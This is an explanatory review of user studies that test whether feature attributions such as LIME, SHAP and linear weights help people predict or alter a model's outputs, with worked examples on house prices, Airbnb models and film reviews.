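# Do feature attributions help people predict or manipulate a model? The evidence from user studies

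## What it means to simulate or manipulate a model, and what a feature attribution shows

A feature attribution scores each part of a machine learning model's input by how much it contributed to the model's prediction. The parts can be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the columns of a table. Software often shows the scores as a heatmap, with colour drawn over the input. A heatmap on an image is also called a saliency map. Attributions became popular because neural networks and other accurate models contain too many internal numbers for anyone to find the reason for a prediction by reading them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gave an early demonstration using a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but the attributions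 revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

For years, most of the evidence that attributions help people consisted of individual examples, which do not establish that attributions help in general. Researchers have since run controlled studies in which participants predict a model's output or edit an input to change the output. The researchers compare participants who have seen attributions with those who have not.

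### Prediction as a test of understanding

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they have to measure it through a task. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that the field judged interpretability largely by "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed simple experiments with lay participants. In *forward simulation*, the participant receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their version of *counterfactual simulation*, the participant also receives the model's output and must say what to change in the input to get a different output.

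Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) illustrate the reasoning in *Evaluating Explanations* with graduate admissions. An applicant studies past applications and the committee's decisions on them, then tries to predict the decisions on new ones. Suppose the committee now attaches reasons to its past decisions. If the reasons communicate how the committee decides, the applicant's predictions should improve, and the size of the improvement measures what the reasons were worth. A form letter about the large number of applicants would improve nothing. In their notation, the simulation accuracy of a student $S$ for a teacher $T$ is

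$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

or in words, the share of inputs $x$ on which the student's prediction $f_S(x)$ equals the teacher's output $f_T(x)$. The teacher is the model under study; the student can be a person or another model. The correct answer for $x$ appears nowhere in the formula.

Later papers have used the name "counterfactual simulation" for two different tasks. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave participants edited inputs and asked them to predict the model's output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting edits. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies by Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), keeps the name for the original task, in which the participant makes the edit. The two skills differ enough to deserve separate names. "Counterfactual simulation" should mean predicting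 the output on an edited input when the original output is known, and "manipulation" should mean editing an input to lower the model's confidence or flip its prediction.

In one respect, manipulation requires less knowledge of the model than forward simulation does. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, a study of hotel reviews built around manipulation, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue that people who have seen only a few examples may learn some associations between words and outputs without understanding how the model combines them. These people would do badly at forward simulation but could still make effective edits.

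All these tasks concern the model's behaviour, but several similar-sounding measurements do not. If a classifier wrongly labels an honest review as fake, a participant who answers "fake" has simulated the classifier correctly but misjudged the review. In some studies, people use attributions to help them spot fake reviews themselves, which measures their knowledge of reviews. Rong and colleagues also treat trust and the accuracy of decisions made with a model's advice as separate measurements. Researchers often measure trust by how frequently people agree with the model, and they count frequent agreement with its wrong decisions as overtrust. Asking people whether they understand the model is not enough either, because across the survey, explanations tended to increase the feeling of understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

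Prediction scores are an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model simulatable, in the strictest sense, if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Even a linear model fails that standard once it has enough features, so a low score may reflect the limits of human arithmetic more than a bad explanation. A high score can also mislead, because a person may work out the correct answer and assume that the model found it. Manipulation tasks ease the arithmetic problem. Researchers need to choose test items carefully to address this kind of guessing.

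### Linear weights, with an invented example

The simplest attributions come from linear models. A linear model multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed weight, or coefficient, and adds up the products. In a classifier with two classes the total is the log-odds of one of them:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the class, $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant called the intercept. The contribution of feature $i$ is the product $w_i x_i$, and $p$ is 0.5 when the contributions and the intercept add up to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug such models.

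In an invented example, a linear classifier flags fake hotel reviews. Each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the review and 0 otherwise. The word "luxury" has a weight of +1.0, "husband" +0.8 and "small" −0.6. The intercept and all other weights are 0. One review contains all three words.

| Words left in the review | Log-odds of fake | Probability of fake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| luxury, husband, small | 1.2 | 0.77 | fake |
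| luxury, small | 0.4 | 0.60 | fake |
| small | −0.6 | 0.35 | genuine |

A participant who has learned only that "husband" counts towards fake can lower the classifier's confidence by 17 points by deleting the word. They don't need to know the other weights or the total. To flip the verdict, they must also find a second word, from knowledge or by trial and error, because the total has to fall below zero and is still 0.4 after the first deletion.

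Predicting the verdict on a new review is harder still, because the verdict depends on the whole sum. If the classifier has a fourth weight, −0.5 for "bathroom", then a new review containing "husband", "small" and "bathroom" totals −0.3 and is classified as genuine, even though "husband" counts towards fake as much as before.

### Attributions for other models

A neural network has no single weight for each word, so an attribution method has to construct the scores. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does so by fitting a small linear model around one input. For a review, LIME deletes words at random to make many altered copies and runs the classifier on each of them. It then looks for the linear model $g$, restricted to a handful of words, that minimises

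$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on the copy $z$, $z'$ records which words the copy retains, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies that stay close to the original review $x$. The weights of $g$ are the attribution. LIME needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs, and so works with any model. If the model is strongly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the review, though, there may be no linear $g$ that fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

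Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, requires access to the network's gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes, which makes it look like a natural substitute for a weight. It breaks down where the output has levelled off. Their example is a network with one feature, whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and the only feature in the network would get no credit. Their remedy is to pick a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and to accumulate the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

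$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example now scores 1. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For the invented review classifier, with an empty review as baseline, the integrated gradients of the log-odds are the three weights. The integrated gradients of the probability are about 0.22, 0.18 and −0.13, which add up to 0.27, the difference between the probability for the review (0.77) and for the empty review (0.50).

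SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in the expected output at the moment its value becomes known. That change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

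$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average. A score therefore depends on what is usual as well as on the weight. If one review in ten contains "luxury" and half of them contain "small", the SHAP scores of the two words in the invented review are +0.9 and −0.3, against raw contributions of +1.0 and −0.6.

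Attribution methods can disagree even when none contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first number. Averaging over the orders in which the two numbers can be changed from baseline to input, as SHAP does, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these answers is "somewhat subjective". Methods also differ widely in practice. When Pruthi and colleagues compared the top tenth of words that each method selected for a sentiment classifier, LIME and integrated gradients had only 16% in common, compared with 10% for random selection.

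Integrated gradients and SHAP were each introduced with a proof that the method is the only one of its class to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and they prove new uniqueness results from different axioms. Such proofs concern the mathematical properties of the scores. Only an experiment can show whether people learn anything about the model from looking at the scores.

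LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all produce *local* explanations, which concern a single prediction. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs. The linear classifier's weight of +0.8 on "husband" is global because it applies to every review. A LIME score of +0.8 would describe the model's behaviour only around one review, and the same word might have no influence in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. This matters in user studies because participants learn from some inputs and answer questions about others.

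### What a fair test needs

People get better at predicting a model just by watching it. A study therefore needs a control group that sees the same inputs and outputs and does the same task without attributions. Only better performance than the control group is evidence that the attributions help. Hase and Bansal used each participant's earlier score as the baseline, testing them after a set of plain examples and again after the same examples with explanations. Participants in this design have had more practice by the second test, whereas a separate control group would get the same practice as the group with attributions.

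The test items also need balancing. The film review classifier in Hase and Bansal's study was right about 81 per cent of the time. On an ordinary sample of reviews, a participant who could tell praise from complaint but knew nothing about the classifier would have scored about 81 per cent at forward simulation. Hase and Bansal therefore chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions in each class, which lowers that participant's score to 50 per cent. In their counterfactual test, each edit had an even chance of leaving the prediction unchanged, so repeating the original output would also score about 50 per cent. They also required an answer to every item, because participants who may skip items will answer only where an explanation plainly applies, which inflates the scores of explanations that cover very few cases.

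A subtler fault is leakage, in which an explanation gives away the model's output for the input being tested. The original form of forward simulation is prone to this because participants see the explanation during the test. LIME's usual display includes the predicted probability. Even without it, a participant who sees +1.0, +0.8 and −0.6 over the words of the invented review can add them up to work out the model's output. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case, an explanation that highlights the first word of the text whenever the output is one class and the second word whenever it is the other. Anyone who notices the pattern can score perfectly without learning how the model uses words.

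The simplest protection is to show attributions in the training phase and withhold them in the test phase. Pruthi et al. and Arora et al. both do this, and *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) uses a similar design. However, this makes the test partly a test of memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

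A researcher can also leave the explanations in view and correct for leakage afterwards. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, do so for explanations written as sentences. For each item they take the gain over a prediction from the input alone. They then divide the items according to whether the explanation by itself suffices to recover the output, and average the gains of the two groups with equal weight:

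$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

where $\text{LAS}_0$ is the average gain on items without leakage and $\text{LAS}_1$ the average gain on items with it. Leakage turned out to be the normal condition. By their estimate about 85 per cent of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked the answer, and about 97 per cent in another. They do not regard a leaking explanation as a bad one; they want to know what it contributes beyond the answer.

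The choice of protocol can change the result. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) evaluated explanations of question-answering models with a judge that could see the explanation and with a student model that learned from explanations during training. For attributions put into template sentences, the judge's and the student's improvements correlated weakly or negatively, so the judge's gains did not carry over to the student.

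Most of the studies report a 95 per cent confidence interval around each effect. This is a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the attributions changed something, while one that includes zero leaves the question open, and a wider interval means more uncertainty about the size of the effect. Hase and Bansal tested whether people predict better after explanations that they rate highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the rate of correct predictions. That range includes a small loss, no change and a modest gain, and they add that they "have not shown that there is no association".

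## House prices: predicting a linear model whose weights are on the screen

When people fail to predict a neural network after seeing attributions, the reason may be that the attributions describe the network inaccurately. Showing people the weights of a linear regression model rules out this explanation, because the weights fully describe the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people can predict such a model's numerical output when they can see its weights. The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

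### One model, shown in four ways

The model estimated the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Its simpler version used two features:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this comes to $1,015,000. Participants saw $1.0 million, because the researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000. A second version kept the two weights and the constant and added six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Both versions explained 82 per cent of the variance in prices. For the main comparisons, the researchers used only apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction.

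The participants were lay people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first experiment randomly split 1,250 participants into five groups of about 250. Four groups had help from a model that used two or eight features, with its weights visible or hidden. The fifth group estimated prices without a model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the four groups with a model differed only in how the screen presented the model.

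In the training phase, participants went through ten apartments. For each one they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate of the price and then learned what the apartment had sold for. The test phase had twelve new apartments. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The simulation error for an apartment is

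$$|m - u_m|$$

where $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_m$ is the participant's guess at it. The researchers averaged this error over the first ten test apartments and kept the last two, which had odd layouts, for a separate question.

During the test, the groups with visible weights could still see them on the screen, next to the apartment's features. This is the most complete form of leakage, since participants could work out the model's prediction with a short calculation. The leakage makes failures more informative, because participants who could not predict the model had all the information they needed and nothing to memorise.

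Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not fit them to the results. They expected people to be best at simulating the two-feature model with visible weights, and to follow its predictions more closely than those of the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They also expected the groups to differ in how well they corrected the model's large mistakes, but did not predict which would do better.

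### Two weights help and eight do not

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. The average simulation errors, in dollars, were as follows.

| Model as shown | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | 132,000 | 12,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | 206,000 | 20,000 |
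| Eight features, weights visible | 261,000 | 26,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | 239,000 | 22,000 |

When the model had two features, participants who could see its weights predicted its output with 36 per cent less error in the first experiment and about 40 per cent less in the second. The preregistered test compared this group with the other three combined, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments (p < 0.001).

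With eight features, the group that saw the weights did slightly worse than the group that did not, but this comparison was not preregistered. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later tested the group with eight visible weights against the other three together and found it significantly worse, but those three include the group with two visible weights, which had by far the lowest error. In the first experiment, the gap between the two eight-feature groups was 22,000 dollars, and the paper's variance tables imply a 95 per cent interval of very roughly 1,000 to 43,000 dollars. It is therefore safe to conclude that the visible weights did not help with eight features, and they may have done a little harm.

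The eight-feature screen contained everything that the two-feature screen did. A participant could have ignored six of the eight weights, worked out the price from the bathrooms and the floor area, and matched the model's rounded prediction on all ten apartments. Participants had no way of knowing this, and their average error was twice as large with eight weights on the screen as with two.

Even the best group predicted the model's output much less accurately than they could have by calculating it. Rounding alone would have put someone who did the two-feature sum exactly about 27,000 dollars off the displayed predictions on average. The group's actual error was almost five times that, or about 11 per cent of the average selling price, so many participants must have been estimating rather than calculating. The experiments did not record how participants reasoned, but later studies of tabular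 attributions asked their participants about this.

The weights were exact and global, so an inaccurate explanation cannot account for these errors. Participants had correct information but found it difficult to use, as one would expect from Lipton's argument about large linear models. The study suggests that eight features may already be too many for lay people without a calculator. However, the eight-feature model also differed in giving a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that participants may have found this confusing or taken it for an error.

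In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 participants also became less accurate at both forward and counterfactual simulation as models became more complex, measured by the number of operations needed to run a model on an input. The effect of size is also consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that participants could not simulate a linear classifier of hotel reviews, in which the features are words.

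Better simulation did not lead people to make better use of the model. On the ten ordinary apartments, price estimates differed from the model's predictions by an average of $155,000 in the group with two visible weights and $151,000 in the group with eight hidden weights. The gap between the two groups was well within chance. Participants in all four groups would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model.

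### An apartment with three bathrooms

The last two test apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model's weight of 350,000 dollars per bathroom inflated its predictions. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for 649,000 dollars, but the two-feature model predicted 1.19 million. The other was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model predicted 1.5 million for it. The researchers measured the gap between each participant's own price estimate and the model's prediction. They took a larger gap as a sign that the participant had noticed the mistake and corrected for it, though it does not show that the participant knew why the model was wrong.

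The researchers guessed that visible weights would help people notice an absurd prediction, since they could see what the model adds for each bathroom. But for the three-bathroom apartment, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's 1.5 million than participants who could not (p = 0.003). For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups departed from the model by similar amounts. In the second experiment, the researchers preregistered the hypothesis that visible weights would be harmful, and the result for the three-bathroom apartment came out the same way.

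A third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, did not reproduce the harm. It had a different purpose, which was to measure how far people move from their own first estimate towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the participant's estimate before seeing the prediction $m$, and $u_2$ is the estimate afterwards. In a small trial run, participants who had seen the two weights on earlier apartments unexpectedly gave *first* estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, apparently because they had learned the weights and begun to price apartments with them. To prevent this, the researchers collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model. Participants with visible weights then corrected the model's mistakes as well as the others did.

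Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons for the discrepancy. The first is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen draw attention away from the apartment, so people miss its odd layout. In the third experiment, participants had already considered each apartment without the model. The second reason is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants gave their price while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction, which was much too high if they had guessed accurately.

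The fourth experiment tested this account on 800 new participants, using only the two-feature model. The researchers removed the guessing step, so participants no longer had that anchor. Half the participants saw a message in red whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The test included the three-bathroom apartment from before and an even more unusual one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average price estimates, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

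| Group | 726 square feet (model: 1.5) | 350 square feet (model: 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no message | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Weights hidden, no message | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Weights visible, message | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weights hidden, message | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't, by about $110,000 for both apartments. With the message, this difference disappeared for the first apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the second.

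The harm therefore appeared in three of the four experiments. Anchoring on a simulated prediction cannot be the whole cause, because the harm persisted when nobody had simulated anything. The evidence for overload is weaker. The message told people exactly what was odd about the apartment, so it should have helped them whatever their reason for overlooking it. Two weights and a constant are also not much information to take in. Visible weights may instead have persuaded people that the model had good grounds for its price. The third experiment offers some support for this explanation, since the two groups with visible weights moved 64 per cent of the way towards the model's predictions, against 55 and 60 per cent for the groups with hidden weights. A study that tracked where participants looked, or asked them to think aloud, could separate the two explanations.

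### Choosing between two models of Airbnb prices

People who can't reproduce a model's calculations might still be able to tell from its weights whether it is accurate. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this with 796 participants on Mechanical Turk and models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. For each of ten pairs of models, participants chose the one they expected to be more accurate on new listings. The screen showed both models' predictions and errors on a single listing, along with a bar chart of each model's most important features. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers scored both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right choice.

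Each bar chart came from one of four sources. Two were ridge and lasso regression, types of linear regression that keep the weights small during training. Their charts showed the model's own weights, as in the apartment study. The third was SHAP, applied to a separate pair of models. The fourth was a set of random numbers, which Dinu and colleagues call a "placebo explanation". This is a stricter control than an empty screen because participants still have a chart to look at. Half the participants saw models with 19 numerical features, and the other half saw models with eight more features, mostly categories such as room type. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50.

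| Source of the bar chart | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP scores | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Real weights beat random numbers by about five points with 19 features but did worse than random numbers with 27. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo score reached 60.2 per cent because participants with nothing else to go on picked the model with the smaller error shown on the screen for each listing, which was the right choice for six of the ten.

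SHAP's 69.5 per cent is the best result, but its two models were also the easiest to tell apart. On the 27-feature data, they had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. On the 19-feature data, the ridge models had 0.448 and 0.440, so participants had practically no difference to find. These differences make it impossible to rank the methods from this experiment. The more useful finding is that novices did not reliably do better with exact weights than with random ones.

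The charts displayed from one to 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on the choices (the estimated change in the log-odds of a correct answer was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.06). In the apartment study, however, participants simulated the model much better when it had two visible weights than when it had eight. The two results are compatible, because each extra weight in a simulation task requires another multiplication and addition, whereas a person comparing two bar charts can look at the longest bars and ignore the rest. Dinu and colleagues question whether being able to simulate a model is a good proxy for interpretability in general, but they do not dispute the apartment results.

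## Film reviews and incomes: five explanation methods against a baseline

The apartment study showed that people can fail to use a model's weights even when those weights describe the model exactly. LIME only approximates a neural network, so participants face the same arithmetic with an explanation that may contain errors. Hase and Bansal measured how much LIME and four other kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of what neural networks would output. One network labelled single-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83 per cent of the time.

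### Two tests, each taken twice

The study took four precautions that no earlier simulation study had combined. The explanations never covered the prediction being tested, each participant provided a baseline score, the model was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, and participants could not skip items.

Earlier studies lacked some or all of these. In three of them, participants predicted the model's output for the same inputs that the explanations covered. In one of the three, a 2018 study by Dong Nguyen, participants saw a text with its important words highlighted and guessed the classifier's label. In a post summarising 70 interpretability papers, Hase and Shen report that participants using the best highlighting method were right 79 per cent of the time on one dataset and 86.8 per cent on another. Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of that accuracy came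 from the highlights and how much from reading the text.

The forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the network's predictions. They then put these examples away and predicted the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they had. Next they studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations. Finally, they predicted the outputs for the same test inputs again, with no explanations in view. The estimated effect of the explanations is the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

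In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct label, the network's prediction and an edited version of the input, and had to predict the network's output for the edited version. After 16 or 32 items, they went through the same items again with an explanation of the network's prediction for each original input. There was no separate learning phase, and participants could consult the explanation while they decided, so they had nothing to memorise.

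A program made the edits, either by changing one to three entries in an income record at random or by replacing a few words in a review, usually no more than five, with words that occur in similar contexts. It generated 10,000 variants of each input and picked one at random from those with the required prediction, so that about half the edits changed the network's output. The edited reviews often read strangely, and Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such wording. They kept these reviews because the network still produces an output for them, and they wanted to test how well people understood all of its behaviour.

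The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involve probabilities. Each student learned one method and took a screening test on it. Excluding two who did badly on the test and a third who finished implausibly fast left 29, the number Hase and Bansal give in their conference slides. Ten of them came back for a second session with a different dataset and method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The two datasets and five methods make ten combinations, most with only three or four tests.

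### What the participants saw

Of the five methods, only LIME consists solely of a feature attribution. Its display showed five features with their weights, the sum of those weights, a baseline (the intercept of LIME's linear model), and the total of that sum and the baseline. For reviews, the total approximates the network's probability of "positive", so a total below 0.5 suggests a negative prediction.

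One review in the counterfactual test described a film as "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The network had labelled the review negative, and participants in the LIME group saw these numbers.

| Part of the display | Value |
|---|---|
| look | +0.15 |
| best | +0.10 |
| teenagers | −0.08 |
| they | −0.12 |
| cynical | −0.18 |
| Sum of weights | −0.13 |
| Baseline | 0.54 |
| Total | 0.41 |

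The edited version had "crass" instead of "cynical" and "deliberate" instead of "serious". If "crass" counts against the film as much as "cynical" does, and "deliberate" has no weight, the total stays at 0.41 and the verdict stays negative. If "crass" also has no weight, the total rises to 0.59 and the verdict flips. LIME scores only the words in the original review, so the display contained no weight for "crass". Participants had to guess how the network would treat the word, mostly from their own knowledge of English.

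Of the other methods, Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network will very probably repeat its prediction. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that turn the input into a version with the opposite prediction. Prototype shows the stored training example most similar to the input, with scores for the features that contribute most to the similarity. Composite combines all four kinds of explanation.

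Unlike the others, Prototype is itself a neural network, which gives each input the class of the most similar stored example. It therefore explains its own predictions, while LIME, Anchor and Decision Boundary explain those of an ordinary network. The two networks were about equally accurate, but people may have found one easier to predict than the other.

### Two gains among twenty estimates

Before they saw any explanations, participants correctly predicted 62.67 per cent of the outputs for reviews and 70.74 per cent for incomes. The table shows the change in percentage points once participants had explanations, with the margin of the 95 per cent interval. Each response counts twice, once under its dataset and once under its type of test.

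| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
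| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. LIME raised accuracy on incomes from about 71 to 82 per cent (p = .014), and Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test from about 63 to 73 per cent (p = .032). On reviews, LIME made almost no difference (p = .834). The highest group score on reviews was 66.47 per cent.

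LIME's gain on incomes combines the forward and counterfactual tests, and the paper does not separate them, so it does not measure forward simulation alone. On forward simulation, LIME's gain across both datasets was 5.70 points and could be due to chance (p = .197). Later papers have blurred this distinction. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains software agents to predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and presents its forward simulation results as corroborating the human evidence from this study.

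In the forward test, plain examples seem to have helped participants more than explanations did. After studying 16 inputs with their outputs, participants already predicted 69.71 per cent of the network's outputs, almost 20 points more than they would have scored by always giving the correct label. None of the explanations clearly improved that score.

The results are too imprecise to establish that LIME works for tabular data but not for text. LIME's gain was 10.26 points larger on incomes than on reviews, but the margins in the table imply an interval for this difference of roughly −3 to +23 points. A difference is plausible because every income record has the same columns, so a weight on education in one record may also apply to the next. Two reviews may have no important word in common, in which case the weights for one have little bearing on the other. Hase and Bansal say only that methods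 which succeed in one domain "might not work equally well in another".

Composite's participants also saw LIME's weights, yet they gained only 0.33 points on incomes, about 11 fewer than participants who saw LIME alone. This gap is small enough to have arisen by chance. If it is real, the other explanations may have distracted participants from the weights, much as eight visible weights were harder to use than two in the apartment study.

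### Two edited reviews

The paper works through two items from the counterfactual test that show how a participant could use LIME's weights and where the weights don't help. In the first, the network had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

LIME's positive weights for "funny" and "moment", added to the baseline, came to 1.04. The main negative word was "sucks", at −0.23. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers". If "bothers" also had a weight of −0.23, the total would be about 0.8, well above the 0.5 threshold. "Bothers" would need more than twice the negative weight of "sucks" to change the verdict. A participant who reasoned this way would have correctly predicted that the verdict would stay positive.

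In the LIME and Prototype groups combined, three of six participants got this item right before they saw the explanations, and five of six did afterwards. Two extra correct answers are weak evidence, since six people guessing by coin toss would get at least five right about one time in nine. The figures also don't show how many of the extra correct answers came from the LIME group. Prototype's explanation pointed to the same answer in a different way, by showing a stored review that also balanced criticism with praise.

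The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the network also labelled positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". This time the label changed to negative.

LIME's display did not indicate that. The baseline was 0.91, and none of the five listed words had a weight larger than 0.04 in either direction. The edit replaced three of those words. Without them, the baseline and the two remaining weights still add up to at least 0.83. A participant who trusted these numbers would have wrongly predicted a positive verdict with some confidence.

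Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to identify the features necessary for the positive prediction, meaning those without which the prediction would have changed. But LIME estimates its weights for a review by deleting words, so 0.04 may accurately measure the effect of deleting "human". The prediction may instead have changed because "devoid" pushed the network strongly towards negative, and an attribution for the original sentence can't contain a weight for a word that isn't in it. If so, even a correct attribution would have misled anyone who used it to predict the effect of a substitution.

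The other explanations did no better. Anchor's rule, that a review containing "bittersweet" would be positive, did not apply because the edited sentence no longer contained that word. Decision Boundary offered a different negative sentence, about a "sappy" film, and participants could not easily judge whether it resembled the edited sentence in the ways that affected the network's prediction. Prototype showed a stored review but marked no important words. Only seven of 13 participants got the item right after seeing the explanations, and no group improved on its earlier score.

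### Ratings did not predict correct answers

Many studies of explanations simply ask people how good the explanations are. Hase and Bansal also asked this, so they could compare the ratings with test scores. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the system had reached its prediction. Hase and Bansal told them to judge the reasons and ignore whether the prediction was right.

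LIME received the highest average rating on both datasets, 4.78 for reviews and 5.36 for incomes, even though it had improved predictions on reviews by just one point. Composite was also among the best rated on both datasets but had no clear gain on either. Prototype had the lowest rating on incomes, at 4.20, yet it was the only method with a significant gain in the counterfactual test.

Averages for five methods can't show whether higher ratings go with more correct predictions, so the researchers also looked at individual items from the counterfactual test. In this test, participants rated the explanation of an input and then predicted the output for an edited version of it. On incomes, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points in correct predictions. The range for reviews was almost the same. Some people give high ratings to everything,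 so the researchers also measured each rating against the participant's own average. On reviews, a rating one standard deviation above that average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points.

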